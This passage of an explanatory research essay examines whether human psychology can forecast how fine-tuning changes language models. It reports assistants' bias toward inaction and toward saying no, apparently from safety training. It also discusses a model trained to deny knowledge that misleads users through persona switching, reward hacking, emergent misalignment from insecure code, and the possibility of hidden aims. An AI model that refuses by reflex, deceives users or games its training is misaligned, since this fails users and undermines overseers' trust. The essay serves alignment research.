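where I is how far apart one person's two colours are and P is how far apart different people's colours are. If everybody draws their answers from the same shared set of associations, I and P are about equal and d is near zero. For people, the average was 15.82. A second task asked, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From such judgements, a statistical model put the probability that people hold more than one concept of an animal at 0.43 on average, and 0.69 for an American politician.

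Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 different people in the colour task by either making the models' answers more random or giving each simulated person an age, home town and occupation. None of the ten models was as diverse as people. Models trained on preferences between answers were generally less diverse than similar models without that training. In four of the five pairs, the comparison model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the study mostly isolates the effect of preference training. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters.

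We would expect roughly this loss of variety if post-training favours one character, but it occurred even though the models had been told to be many different people. This affects forecasts that rely on other characters being available. For instance, an observer-based forecast that some new training will turn the Assistant into a cynic depends on the model still having a clear idea of a cynic after post-training.

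### A bias towards doing nothing

Post-training can also add a bias that looks human. People tend to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than the same harm they let happen, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the answers of several assistants with those of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and found that the assistants preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

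The models also seemed more generous than people when a dilemma set self-interest against the common good, but this too depended on whether generosity required them to act. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people took the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models took it about half the time when it meant doing something, such as leaving a job, and 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

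Most of the models had a second bias that people lacked, a tendency to say no whichever way a question was worded. If a friend needs help during a meeting, we can ask "Do you leave to help?" or "Do you stay instead of helping?", and a consistent adviser who says no to one should say yes to the other. According to 404 Media, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

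Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not. This is only one family of models, but the result is a reason to worry about predicting a model's behaviour from its likeness to people. The chatbot apparently acquired its omission bias when developers trained it to be a good assistant, though a psychologist who found the bias would naturally suppose that it came from people. Learning to refuse dangerous requests might have given the chatbot a general habit of saying no and leaving things alone. This explanation is a guess, but it requires no theory of human moral judgement.

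Binz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human-like biases disappeared with more post-training. Post-training removes some human biases and strengthens others, so a forecaster can't assume that an assistant is a more rational version of a person.

### Who else might have aims

All these forecasts also assume that the Assistant's character determines how an AI assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues ask whether anything else in the system might have aims of its own, meaning that it prefers some outcomes, predicts what its actions will lead to and acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. They describe several possibilities and say they don't know which is right.

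| View | What has aims besides the Assistant | What a forecast from the Assistant's character would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network itself, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask | Whatever the creature does for its own ends, with the mask on or off |
| Router | At most a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use | The effects of switching between personas |
| Actor | Another human-like persona who plays the Assistant | Moments when the actor bends the part to suit himself |
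| Narrative | Perhaps nothing, but the model is writing a story with a plot | A plot in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupt |
| Operating system | Nothing, because the network only simulates | None of its aims, though the simulation can still go wrong |

The router is the least familiar of these and perhaps the hardest to forecast. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The switch would mislead the user even though neither character had lied. On an observer-based forecast, training on false denials will make the Assistant more dishonest elsewhere. That would be right only if the model had learned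 to write as the lying Alice, but its answers in training would be the same either way.

Marks and colleagues think that what models write outside dialogues is evidence against the strongest shoggoth view, in which an alien creature has its own plans. Such a creature could have revealed its plans there. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued as though the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might. But a creature that preferred to hide its plans would have produced the same text, so this result rules out only a creature that doesn't hide them.

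Other results count against the strictest operating-system view, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text. In the earlier coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike its base model, favoured the side of a user's coin that led to a task the Assistant likes. The preference held when the researchers paired five liked tasks with five disliked ones and swapped heads and tails. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to continue a document that began as instructions for making anthrax, changing the subject every time, although nobody had addressed it as an assistant.

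The coin flips fit several of the views. The network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. It may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want. Or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, as they may have done in Psych-201. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which is right. A more mundane possibility is that safety training taught the model to steer any text away from harm, which would easily explain the anthrax document and perhaps the coin flips. Repeating the experiment with harmless tasks that the Assistant finds tedious would show whether its preferences affect the results even when no harm is at stake.

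For a forecaster, the leak is less worrying than the shoggoth. Someone who understands the Assistant can still predict roughly what will happen if its traits leak into other text. But if the network has its own aims, which only happen to agree with the Assistant's today, nobody can tell from the Assistant's character when they will stop agreeing.

### More reinforcement learning

Companies now use much more reinforcement learning in post-training, and Marks and colleagues expect the increase to continue. They consider whether more reinforcement learning will make the persona selection model less useful.

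Networks can learn to pursue goals without imitating human characters. Some have started from random parameters and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy. If reinforcement learning can also build such abilities in a language model, more of it gives the model more chances to develop aims that no character in its pre-training text would have.

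Researchers disagree about how much the later stages of training teach a model. One common view is that they mostly draw out abilities the base model already had. For example, a model that has read both good and bad code learns to write only good code. Marks and colleagues cite a study that supports this view, in which models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pre-training text. They also cite one that doesn't, in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. A base model and its post-trained version share most of the internal features that researchers can find, and in one study under 1 per cent were new. But features from pre-training may be easier for people to recognise, so researchers may be overlooking new ones.

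The kind of task probably matters as well as the amount of training. Most post-training still takes place in conversations, where a knowledgeable and helpful person could have given the answers that developers reward. A model can learn those answers by adjusting a character it already knows how to write. This would be much harder if developers trained it to read industrial sensors or run hundreds of factories at once, since no person in its training text does anything similar. Human psychology would also be less useful for predicting the model's behaviour, because nobody has studied how people behave when doing such tasks.

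Marks and colleagues say that the persona selection model didn't seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They already found the idea helpful, and they report no measurements. Anthropic's work on reward hacking is somewhat better evidence. Permission to cheat prevented most of the broader misalignment, so what the cheating implied about the Assistant still mattered under reinforcement learning. The widening gap in Psych-201 is evidence of the opposite only if a model that predicts people less well also generalises less like a character, which nobody has shown.

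Pre-training text now also contains many conversations with earlier AI assistants and much writing about them, so a new model can learn from it what an assistant is like. Marks and colleagues think this could keep the Assistant recognisable as a character even as developers use more reinforcement learning. However, the character would be based less on people. The persona selection model could then remain correct while human psychology became a poorer guide to how new models behave, and developers might predict more from the behaviour of recent assistants than from psychology.

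## How the claim can be tested

Most experiments so far were designed for other purposes, so they test the psychological claim only indirectly. A direct test needs a standard way to measure generalisation. Daniel Tan, the first author of the inoculation study that used Spanish and capital letters, proposes pairing a narrow training set with tests far outside it. The 6,000 insecure programs and the question about dinner guests are one such pair. Several rules should fit the training set about equally well, so that the test shows which one the model learns by default. With enough pairs, researchers could build something like a personality profile of how a model generalises, then change one part of its training and see whether the profile changes.

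The measure records only what a model did. To test a psychological prediction, someone has to say beforehand what a person would do in the model's place, or what an onlooker would expect the model to do.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) built a large set of such pairs in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, including agreeableness, narcissism and power-seeking, and fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time. After each run, they tested the model on all 24 traits. They call the change in the untrained traits "spillover" and measure it in standard deviations of the model's scores.

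They also fine-tuned each model on examples meant to teach no trait. Qwen3.5-9B then showed less care for the user, by 0.34 standard deviations. The average fall was 0.99 across the runs that taught it some other trait. A model can therefore get worse in ways that have little to do with what it was taught, so any test of psychology's predictions needs a copy of the model trained on neutral material for comparison. The models being compared should also have learned the trained behaviour about equally well, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that behaviour usually spreads further when a model has learned it more thoroughly.

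The table lists five designs. Some come from published studies, and others combine published methods in ways that the original studies did not.

| Design | What varies | What researchers measure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched training | Whether the learner is a person or a model | Changes on the same later tests | Published for facts; the version for conduct is a new combination |
| Diverging cases | The circumstances around the same behaviour, such as pay | Behaviour once those circumstances are gone | New combination |
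| Altered pre-training | The text a model learns from first | How far behaviour spreads after identical fine-tuning | Parts published; new combination |
| Base model and assistant | Whether the model has had post-training | Spillover, and how well psychology forecasts it | Published by Hunter and colleagues |
| Registered forecasts | Who makes the forecast, and by what method | Accuracy compared with simple rivals | Published with AI forecasters; the human panels are a new combination |

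### Training people and models alike

Han and McClelland taught people and models the same chess rankings and gave them the same test. A similar experiment could test conduct, using a simulated shop. People recruited online and copies of a model would answer customers' questions and get feedback after every answer. The feedback would favour answers that play down a product's faults for some learners, and frank answers for a control group. All the learners would then do tasks unrelated to shops, such as reporting their own score on a puzzle, advising a friend about a loan or marking a stranger's essay.

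For each task, researchers would compare the learners who had practised overselling with the control group, separately for people and models. If models change as people do, the two sets of changes should match task by task, including the tasks on which people don't change at all. Suppose the people became slightly less honest about their puzzle scores and were otherwise unaffected. It would then count against the claim if the models also began to insult the essay writers, or if they oversold products but stayed perfectly honest everywhere else. Agreement on the puzzle scores alone would show little, because the comparisons with a learner, an onlooker and a corpus all predict some spread of dishonesty.

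The changes in people would probably be small, as they were in the 2024 replication of the dissonance experiment. Researchers would need to check how well two halves of their human sample agree, because that agreement roughly limits how closely a model can match people.

The main confound is that people and models would not get quite the same training. People know that they are in an experiment, think about the feedback and get bored. They may also learn faster, as they did in the chess study. Stopping every learner at the same accuracy would equalise how much they had learned but not how they had learned. The training method matters even between models. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 between the spillover from imitating examples and the spillover from reinforcement learning. A mismatch between models and people could therefore come from the training method rather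 than the model's prior. Running the shop experiment with both methods would help, and reinforcement learning is closer to the way people learn from feedback.

It would also be unethical to spend weeks teaching volunteers to be cruel, so this design can test forecasts about overselling or carelessness but not about malice, which developers fear most.

### Cases that separate the learner from the onlooker

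Pay is the most promising case in the earlier table of diverging forecasts. Researchers would start with an assistant that already helps beginners patiently and fine-tune three copies on the same patient answers, changing only the training prompts. They would promise the assistant a bonus for each answer in one set of prompts, mention a bonus for a different team in another, and leave money out of the third. They would also leave money out of all the test prompts.

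The learner-based forecast is that only the copy promised a bonus will become less patient than it was before training. An onlooker would expect no copy to become less patient. The forecast based on co-occurrence is that both copies whose prompts mentioned money will change in the same way, because the words around the answers are so similar.

Adding a surprise bonus would not test whether the model responds like the children who kept their interest in drawing after getting an unexpected certificate. A language model processes text from left to right, so a bonus announced after an answer can't affect what the model learns from that answer. This copy would therefore behave like the unpaid one for a reason unrelated to motivation.

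A fall in patience could also come from drift, the tendency of a model to change in similar ways whatever it learns. Drift is the main confound, and a serious one, because Qwen3.5-9B showed much less care for users after unrelated training. The change in patience in the unpaid copy measures the drift. The result would favour the learner-based forecast only if patience fell further in the copy with the bonus than in both the unpaid copy and the copy whose prompts mentioned another team's bonus.

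The observer-based forecast should come from real people. Researchers could ask a few hundred to read a sample of the training conversations, rate the assistant's character and predict how it would treat the next beginner. Without their answers, an experimenter who already knows the result can choose whichever imagined observer fits it, either the logical onlooker or one like the real readers of the essays about Castro.

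Stories provide another case where the predictions differ. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters, after which the Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled. Such stories give no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, so a strict onlooker would not have predicted any change. People may pick up habits from characters they identify with, so the result looks a little more like human learning than like an onlooker's judgement. But a network may also represent similar characters in overlapping ways, so that changing one changes the other. Researchers could measure how much the resemblance matters by giving the same vice to a patient tutor in some stories and to a pirate in others, but this would not distinguish between the two explanations.

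### Changing what a model reads first

Researchers could run the thought experiment about aliens by pre-training copies of a model on different versions of the same text. The first version would be ordinary writing, in which people who hide flaws in their work tend to behave badly elsewhere. For the second, a language model would rewrite the relevant passages so that these people are unusually kind to strangers. The third would leave out every document that shows how such people treat others. Researchers would then fine-tune all the copies identically on code with hidden security holes.

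If the first copy became hostile, the second kinder and the third neither, the text would evidently have set the prior. If all three became equally hostile, the cause would more likely be the network's design or the optimiser. Researchers have seen something similar with image networks, which tended to recognise objects by texture when trained on ordinary photographs, but learned to use shape when trained on photographs repainted so that texture didn't help.

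Earlier experiments with controlled text were about word order, the names of objects and descriptions of AIs. The experiment closest to this design varied how much of the pre-training data showed a misaligned way of doing a task, but not what sort of person behaves that way, which is what a psychological forecast depends on.

Changing the training text can easily alter more than researchers intended. Removing unpleasant characters may make a model worse at understanding conflict in general, and a language model that rewrites documents may pass on its own habits. In an experiment by Hunter and colleagues, a Llama model trained on ordinary answers by Qwen3-8B moved towards Qwen's traits, with a correlation of 0.90 across traits. The correlation was 0.71 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers, and 0.38, no better than chance, when a Nemotron model did. Researchers should therefore have the same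 language model rewrite passages in all three versions, changing the behaviour in only one, and remove an equal amount of unrelated text from the versions they don't filter.

The other difficulty is that pre-training several large models is expensive, and small ones may not generalise in the ways that matter. One team tried to reproduce a range of surprising results, including some from training on harmless facts about historical people, and failed with every model of up to 14 billion parameters that they tried. Soligo and colleagues got broad misalignment from bad medical advice in a model with only half a billion parameters, so such advice might be a better training set here than insecure code. If fine-tuning on it changed none of the three small copies, the experiment would provide very little evidence about the effect of the pre-training text.

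### A base model and its assistant

If pre-training gives a model human-like priors and post-training removes them, human psychology should predict the effects of fine-tuning better for a base model than for the assistant built from it. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and its base version in the same way, then compared both results with a prediction from research on human personality.

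Claude Opus 5.5 made the forecast. It matched each of the 24 traits to the nearest one that psychologists have measured in people, and assumed that training one trait would move another in proportion to their correlation in people. For example, narcissistic people tend to score low on the trait honesty-humility, so training a model to be narcissistic should make it less honest and humble.

The rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.32 for the base model and 0.35 for the assistant, so post-training did not make this forecast worse. That is some evidence against the worry that psychology predicts only how base models generalise. But the difference is small, each training run was done only once, and the comparison covers one pair of models.

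The main confound is that an assistant has less room to change in some directions. Post-training had already made Qwen3.5-9B agreeable and caring, and fine-tuning on examples of these traits didn't noticeably strengthen them. Hunter and colleagues excluded runs that didn't shift the trait they trained, five of the 24 for the assistant and one for the base model, so the two correlations come from somewhat different sets of traits. Drift also moved the assistant towards its base version, so part of the assistant's apparent generalisation may come from losing the effects of its post-training.

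Training honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, close to the forecast of 0.60, but training narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08, far less than forecast. No forecast based on a simple correlation could have got both right, because a correlation is the same in both directions. Even if narcissists are usually less humble, making someone more narcissistic may not make them less humble.

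The effects of training for cooperation all contradicted the forecast. The models became less agreeable and less caring, by 0.52 each, and more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84. This could be explained after the fact by saying that cooperative people are easily led. Drift may explain part of it without any psychology, since Qwen3.5-9B also cared less about users and complied with more harmful requests after training on other traits.

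Eight examples in the prompt predicted the effects of fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.67 for the base model but only 0.16 for the assistant. A developer who tries to preview the effects of training on a dataset by showing a few examples to a finished assistant may therefore learn almost nothing about them.

### Registering forecasts before training

None of these designs shows whether people can use psychology to forecast the results of a training run. To test that, researchers would ask psychologists, lay people and machine-learning researchers for probabilities before training starts, and publish or lock the answers. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, says that cognitive science has had little influence on how companies develop advanced AI. That may be why the published comparisons don't include psychologists' forecasts.

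Each forecaster would see a sample of the training data, a description of the model and a list of possible misbehaviours. Within each of the three professions, researchers would randomly choose some forecasters to imagine themselves in the model's place and others to describe the character behind the answers, and would give the rest no advice. Random assignment would show whether either method helps. Comparing the professions can't show this, because psychologists and machine-learning researchers differ in much besides their knowledge of psychology.

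Suppose four training runs could each produce deception, and it appears in the first two. A psychologist had given probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The Brier score is the average squared error:

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.7 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²] / 4 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.045

Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A rival who used distances inside the network predicted 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives an error of (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.095. The psychologist has the lowest error of the three.

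Four cases would prove nothing, though. The psychologist and the rival both favoured the correct outcome every time, and the psychologist scored better only because each prediction was bolder by 0.1. If any one of the four outcomes had gone the other way, the two would have tied. With the second run reversed, for instance, both would score 0.145. Someone who picked outcomes by tossing a coin would also get all four right one time in 16.

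With forecasts like these, the bolder forecaster does better in the long run only if the favoured outcome happens more than 75 per cent of the time. If it happens 80 per cent of the time, the bolder forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) after about 250 independent cases. Cases that share a model or a dataset aren't independent, so a real tournament would need more. Even Chen and colleagues drew their test cases from only five models.

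Forecasters also need practice in giving probabilities. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the four measurements that their best system uses, it ranked the cases almost as well as that system did (AUROC 0.785). But its probabilities were less accurate than simply giving every case the overall rate (Brier score 0.206 versus 0.17). A psychologist might likewise correctly judge which dataset is more dangerous but greatly overestimate the danger of both. Reporting both scores would show this, and practice on cases with known results might correct it.

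### The rivals that psychology has to beat

Hunter and colleagues compared several forecasts of the effects of fine-tuning, though none came from a human forecaster.

| Forecast | What it requires | Rank correlation with the results |
|---|---|---|
| The model forecasts its own changes | Questions to the model | 0.24 |
| Correlations between traits in people | Claude and the personality research | 0.32 |
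| Claude with no theory | Claude and the test questions | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Every run will resemble neutral training | Three neutral training runs | 0.34 |
| Every run will resemble the average of the others | Many training runs on the same model | 0.58 |
| The model will act as it does when told to have the trait | A prompt, with no training | 0.58 |
| The model will change as other models did | The same training on two other models | 0.71 |

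The psychological forecast is more fairly compared with Claude's forecast without a theory than with the highest correlation, which requires first running the training on other models. Telling Claude to rely on human correlations did not improve its forecasts. Claude may have used some psychology without being told to, so the result counts against adding this particular theory, not against all knowledge of people. The psychological forecast did better, at 0.41, on the pairs of traits with the strongest correlations in people, but this covered only 58 results.

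Telling a model to have a trait was a much better guide, and it also requires no training run. This result does not necessarily count against psychology, even though a developer can give the instruction without any view about human nature. A model told to be narcissistic has to draw on whatever it learned about narcissists from text, and this may predict its behaviour better than the correlations that psychologists find among real people. That would fit the persona selection model, and it would mean that the network has already learned the useful psychology.

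A second rival comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time, taking the values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and tested the effect on 66 values using 11,188 dilemmas in which two values conflict. They then tried to predict these effects from the similarity between values. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the effects, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.45 when they instead compared the model's activations, recorded while it processed answers that supported or opposed each value.

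So a forecaster can't assume that values with similar definitions will move together. But Liu and colleagues used another language model to judge how similar the descriptions were. They did not ask people, who might notice connections that the model missed. In a tournament with human forecasters, psychological forecasts would matter most if they reduced the error of a statistical model that already used the activations, the drift and the results from weaker models. If they didn't, a developer could do without them, even if they were fairly accurate on their own.

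### How people generalise about models

Researchers already have a method for collecting people's expectations on a large scale. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe what they call the human generalisation function, which is how seeing a model answer one question changes people's beliefs about its answer to another. This is the survey of nearly 19,000 examples that MIT reported on. In symbols, the change in belief is

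Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

where b(x | f) is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) is the same belief after seeing how it answered question x′. If someone gives a model a 60 per cent chance on a question about metabolism, sees it fail a chemistry question and lowers the chance to 40, Δ is −0.2.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's beliefs. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages and, after each stage, trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs that probably would. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their beliefs with an AUROC of 0.81. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. People evidently generalise about models in regular ways. They also seem to learn more from a model's wrong answers than from its right ones, since BERT's average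 predicted probability of a change in beliefs was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

People's expectations can follow a regular pattern and still be wrong. In one case, people who saw Llama 2 keep track of players swapping positions in a football match became more confident that it could handle an almost identical problem, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues compared the performance of eight models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best when users would rely on a model they thought more than 50 per cent likely to be right, but worst when they required 99 per cent. Scores at 99 per cent ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, however, and all of these models are now old.

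Researchers could use the same method to make forecasts based on observers' expectations. People would say how likely an assistant is to deceive a customer, read a few of its training examples and then answer again. A predictor trained on their answers could estimate what observers would expect from thousands of datasets without a new survey for each. Researchers would need to check its estimates against new human answers, because Vafa and colleagues asked about a finished model's abilities, not about character or the effects of training. Vafa and colleagues also note that an average can hide differences between people.

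### Models that forecast their own training

A model might predict how it will change better than any psychologist could, but untrained models show little sign of this ability. In Chen and colleagues' study, models that forecast their own misbehaviour had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The task may have been too hard for them, since they were weaker than the leading models that forecast other models' misbehaviour.

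Researchers in a preliminary study tried to teach a model to answer questions as it would after fine-tuning that it had not yet had. They collected 100 sets of slightly harmful advice on subjects such as careers and money, fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on them, and recorded how each copy answered questions on subjects outside its training set. They then trained the original model on prompts that combined a few examples from one set with a question on a different subject. This made it more likely to give the answer that the copy fine-tuned on that set had given.

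On subjects held out for testing, the 4-billion-parameter version of the forecasting model predicted the harmfulness of answers more accurately than simple baselines did, but the half-billion-parameter version did not. These cases are easy to predict, though, once someone has noticed that training on bad advice in one subject can make a model's answers harmful in others, and the study had no human forecasters. A harder case used the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Russia. After training on these names, a model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an overly aggressive one. The forecasting model predicted Belgium and Montenegro, and a historian might have done better.

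Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that after such training, a Llama model partly described how it had behaved before, while a Gemma model changed less and described itself more accurately. Researchers therefore have to test the behaviour again after this training, or use one copy of the model to make the predictions and leave another unchanged.

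Forecasting from past results may be more promising than introspection. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 forecast the outcomes of research ideas correctly 51.9 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on earlier ideas and their outcomes, it was correct 77 per cent of the time. If a forecaster trained this way beat psychologists at predicting the results of fine-tuning, developers would have little practical need for psychology, whether or not models learn as people do.

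### When models have read the papers

Language models are trained on a great deal of psychology, so they can reproduce a human effect without being subject to it. In the bonus experiment, a model might become less patient because its training text includes claims that people lose interest when they are paid. In the earlier calculation with invented probabilities, a fall in patience made the hypothesis that models change as people do twice as likely as the hypothesis that they follow co-occurrence in text. If published accounts of overjustification raise the probability of that fall under the co-occurrence hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.4, the first hypothesis becomes half as likely as the second.

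Results about AI have the same problem. Pre-training data now probably includes articles reporting that models trained on insecure code become malicious. Tice and colleagues showed that descriptions of AIs in pre-training text affect how a model behaves, so a new model might become malicious after training on insecure code partly because its pre-training data included those reports. This can't explain the original result with GPT-4o, since nobody had published it yet.

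Contamination also affects forecasters. Hunter and colleagues withheld their results from Claude Opus 5.5, but its training data may well have included work on emergent misalignment, which could have helped all its forecasts, including the one made without a theory. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because that model's knowledge extended to November 2024. Human forecasters have no knowledge cutoff, so researchers would have to ask them which results they already know and use training sets that nobody has tried before.

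For the trained models, removing psychology papers from the pre-training text would help only partly, because novels and advice columns also describe people who stop enjoying a hobby once it becomes a job. Invented material, such as the religion of grass, is easier to control. Researchers could also fine-tune a model on synthetic articles that falsely report that people who are promised a reward for a task come to love it, check that the model believes the articles, and then run the experiment with the bonus. If the model became more patient, it would be following what it had read about people. If it became less patient despite the articles, a human-like way of learning would become a more plausible explanation, although the model's parameters would still contain the older accounts of overjustification.
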